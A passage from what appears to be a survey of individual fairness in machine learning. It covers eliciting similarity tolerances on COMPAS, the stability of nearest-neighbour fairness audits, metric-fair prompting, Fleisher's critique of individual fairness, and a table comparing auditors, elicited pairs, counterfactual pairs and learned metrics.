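The first repair widens the middle gap to 1/2, which violates the current standard. Keeping that standard doubles the cost. An institution that doesn't know which new standard will apply has to prepare for both, which costs three times as much as preparing for either one alone. With n people, preparing for every possible standard can cost up to n − 1 times as much as preparing for the most expensive one alone.

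Finding out which pairs are similar can therefore greatly reduce how far an institution has to move people's scores. Suppose five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the true tolerance is 0.05, and the similar pairs are either the first and third neighbouring pairs or the second and fourth. An institution that knows the tolerance but not the pairs has to move someone's score by at least 0.4. If it knows the pairs but not the tolerance, it can give both members of each pair the same score, which moves nobody by more than 0.125. If it knows both, it doesn't have to move anyone by more than 0.1.

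Shah proves that, for pools built in this way, giving similar pairs equal scores moves the scores at most twice as far as the best repair does. The proof requires a tolerance of at most half the gap between neighbours, or 1/(2(n − 1)). At a tolerance of 0.039, the smaller of the two medians that Shah measured on COMPAS, the proof covers pools of at most 13 people. When the tolerance is more than half the gap, equalising can move scores much further than necessary. For example, if a pair has a gap of 0.25 and the tolerance is 0.24, moving each score by 0.005 is enough, but equalising moves each by 0.125.

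Getting within a factor of 1 + a of the best repair takes many more answers: the institution has to ask on the order of n²/a² questions about acceptable gaps, where n is the number of people. Suppose that acceptance falls from 50% to 27% when a gap widens by 0.05, and the institution wants to be within 10% of the best repair with 90% confidence. Shah's lower bound is then about 56 answers for five people and 34,000 for a hundred. The bound rises so fast because the tolerances in this construction shrink as the pool grows, while people's answers stay equally noisy. The number of similarity questions does not grow with n if the institution knows in advance which pairs will get the same answers.

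Shah asked people both questions in the COMPAS studies described earlier. In 12,000 answers to the second question, respondents accepted 42% of the gaps in the Black panel and 50% in the white panel. Shah chose the pairs with a metric fitted to ten annotators' majority answers, and the annotators may never have seen some of these pairs. The instructions nevertheless said that the community's standard had already confirmed the pairs as similar.

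The choice of tolerance made a large difference in training. Shah trained networks with a penalty on excess gaps, first with a tolerance of 0.10 for both groups of defendants and then with the measured values of 0.039 and 0.063. The share of similar pairs that violated the measured tolerances fell from 22% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. With a different form of penalty, violations fell only from 31% to 16%. The training data contained two COMPAS risk scores in place of sex and charge severity, so the distances no longer measured exactly what the annotators had judged.

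An auditor answers both of Shah's questions at once, so the bank cannot separate the auditor's view of who is similar from her view of what gap is acceptable.

### Nearest neighbours as a default metric

A bank could avoid asking anyone by running the usual audit, which compares each applicant with, say, the ten nearest neighbours in the data. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* examines what happens when measurement error or a different way of filling in missing values slightly changes the features but not the model's predictions.

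If no applicant's features move by more than ε, the distance between any two applicants changes by at most 2ε. Ben's ten nearest neighbours are therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if the eleventh-nearest person is more than 4ε further away than the tenth. If the tenth is at a distance of 1.00 and the eleventh at 1.03, shifts of 0.01 could swap them. Each neighbour contributes a tenth of Ben's fairness score, so the swap could change his score by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the bank treats everyone as before.

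In experiments on income, bank marketing and COMPAS data, neighbours changed most often on COMPAS, where the tenth and eleventh neighbours tend to be almost equally close. Using the median over the neighbours gave steadier results than using the worst neighbour.

An audit can be stable and still use the wrong distance. Suppose the distance gives postcode so much weight that all of Ben's nearest neighbours live in his district. If the bank rejects everyone from that district, Ben gets the same answer as his neighbours, and the audit detects no violation. An auditor who thought postcode should not matter would compare Ben with someone from across town.

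Text embeddings provide a comparable default for written cases. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used an embedding model to match each question from a medical exam with the most similar one, then had a language model answer the two together, with an instruction to score similar cases similarly. Accuracy rose from 68% to 84%. They did not report whether similar patients received more similar treatment, and their only measure of similarity came from the embedding model.

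### Fleisher's objections

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that individual fairness cannot serve as a definition of fairness and should be one tool among several for reducing algorithmic bias. One reason is that similar treatment is not enough, since a bank that rejects everybody treats similar people alike. The substitutes for a metric share this limitation and depend on the accuracy objective to rule out such policies.

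Another reason is circularity. To decide whether Amira and Ben are relevantly similar, we must first decide which features are relevant, and Fleisher points out that this requires a moral judgment about what fairness demands. For example, *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* concludes that a similarity function for predicting reoffending should include age and sex but leave out race. Someone who thinks it wrong to hold a defendant's youth against them would reject such a metric.

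None of the substitutes avoids that judgment. An auditor makes it case by case, a developer makes it in advance by listing attributes, and whoever sets up a panel makes part of it by choosing the members and the voting rule. Fleisher's argument seems correct as a criticism of the definition, but it is weaker against the methods, which take people's moral views as an input and don't claim to derive them. Ilvento, for instance, treats fairness as something people can identify without necessarily being able to describe it. A counterfactual list has the advantage that its moral premise is short enough to publish. Anyone can dispute the statement "gender should make no difference to a loan", while an auditor's premises are implicit in thousands of separate reactions.

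Fleisher also warns that human arbiters' mistakes can be systematic biases rather than random noise. A poster on the same argument, *What's fair about individual fairness*, adds that consulting more arbiters will not remove these biases. A single auditor has no protection against them either. If prejudice keeps her from seeing that Ben is as creditworthy as Amira, she implicitly places them far apart and never reports the pair.

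Whether a panel protects Ben better than the single auditor did depends on its rule. If four of five members share the prejudice, a majority rule fails him too. If one objection is enough, the fifth member can protect him, but any prejudiced member can also object whenever Ben does better than someone they favour.

Counterfactual pairs are less exposed to this kind of bias because nobody has to judge Ben. Bias can still affect which attributes the developer leaves off the list and which pairs count as asymmetric. Elicited pairs preserve the judges' biases, but they leave a record that others can review before training.

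Fleisher's remaining objection is that some relevant values cannot be measured on a common scale, and that a similarity metric is therefore impossible for many tasks. Suppose Ben resembles Amira in income and Dev in repayment history, and a loan officer sees no way to weigh one resemblance against the other. The methods of Ilvento and of Olson and colleagues both require her to say whom Ben resembles more. Answering "too close to call" would be misleading, because Ilvento's algorithm would then treat the two distances as nearly equal.

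The auditor is in a better position because she only has to decide whether a particular gap is acceptable. Bechavod and colleagues' accuracy guarantee holds even if her answers follow no coherent metric. The people who judge pairs for Jung and colleagues can also say that two applicants may be treated differently. But if a judge can't decide and so doesn't object, the pair has no protection.

### The substitutes and a learned metric compared

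| | Auditor | Elicited pairs | Counterfactual pairs | Learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human effort | Someone checks every batch for as long as the bank is learning; most panel members must list every objection | Each judge answers once, before training (50 pairs each in the COMPAS study) | A developer chooses the attributes; people may also check for asymmetric pairs | People answer many comparisons once; a million or more in some designs |
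| Coverage | Pairs within each audited batch; afterwards, most pairs in an unchanged population | Judged pairs; other pairs only on average | Each input and its edited copies, but not two different people | Every pair, as far as the metric is correct |
| Guarantee | Accuracy close to that of the best fair policy, and violations that grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even if applicants and standards change | Nearly the lowest possible error under the constraints; extends to new people if the sample is very large | None in general; the penalty narrows gaps on the training pairs and may not carry over to new terms | The estimate approaches the true metric if people's answers fit the assumed model |
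| Evidence on real data | No published experiments | 43 students judging COMPAS defendants, with results on training data only | Many experiments on text classifiers and language models, and a few on tables of personal data | Human judgments on COMPAS; word embeddings; income data with pairs derived from outcomes; real features with simulated answers |
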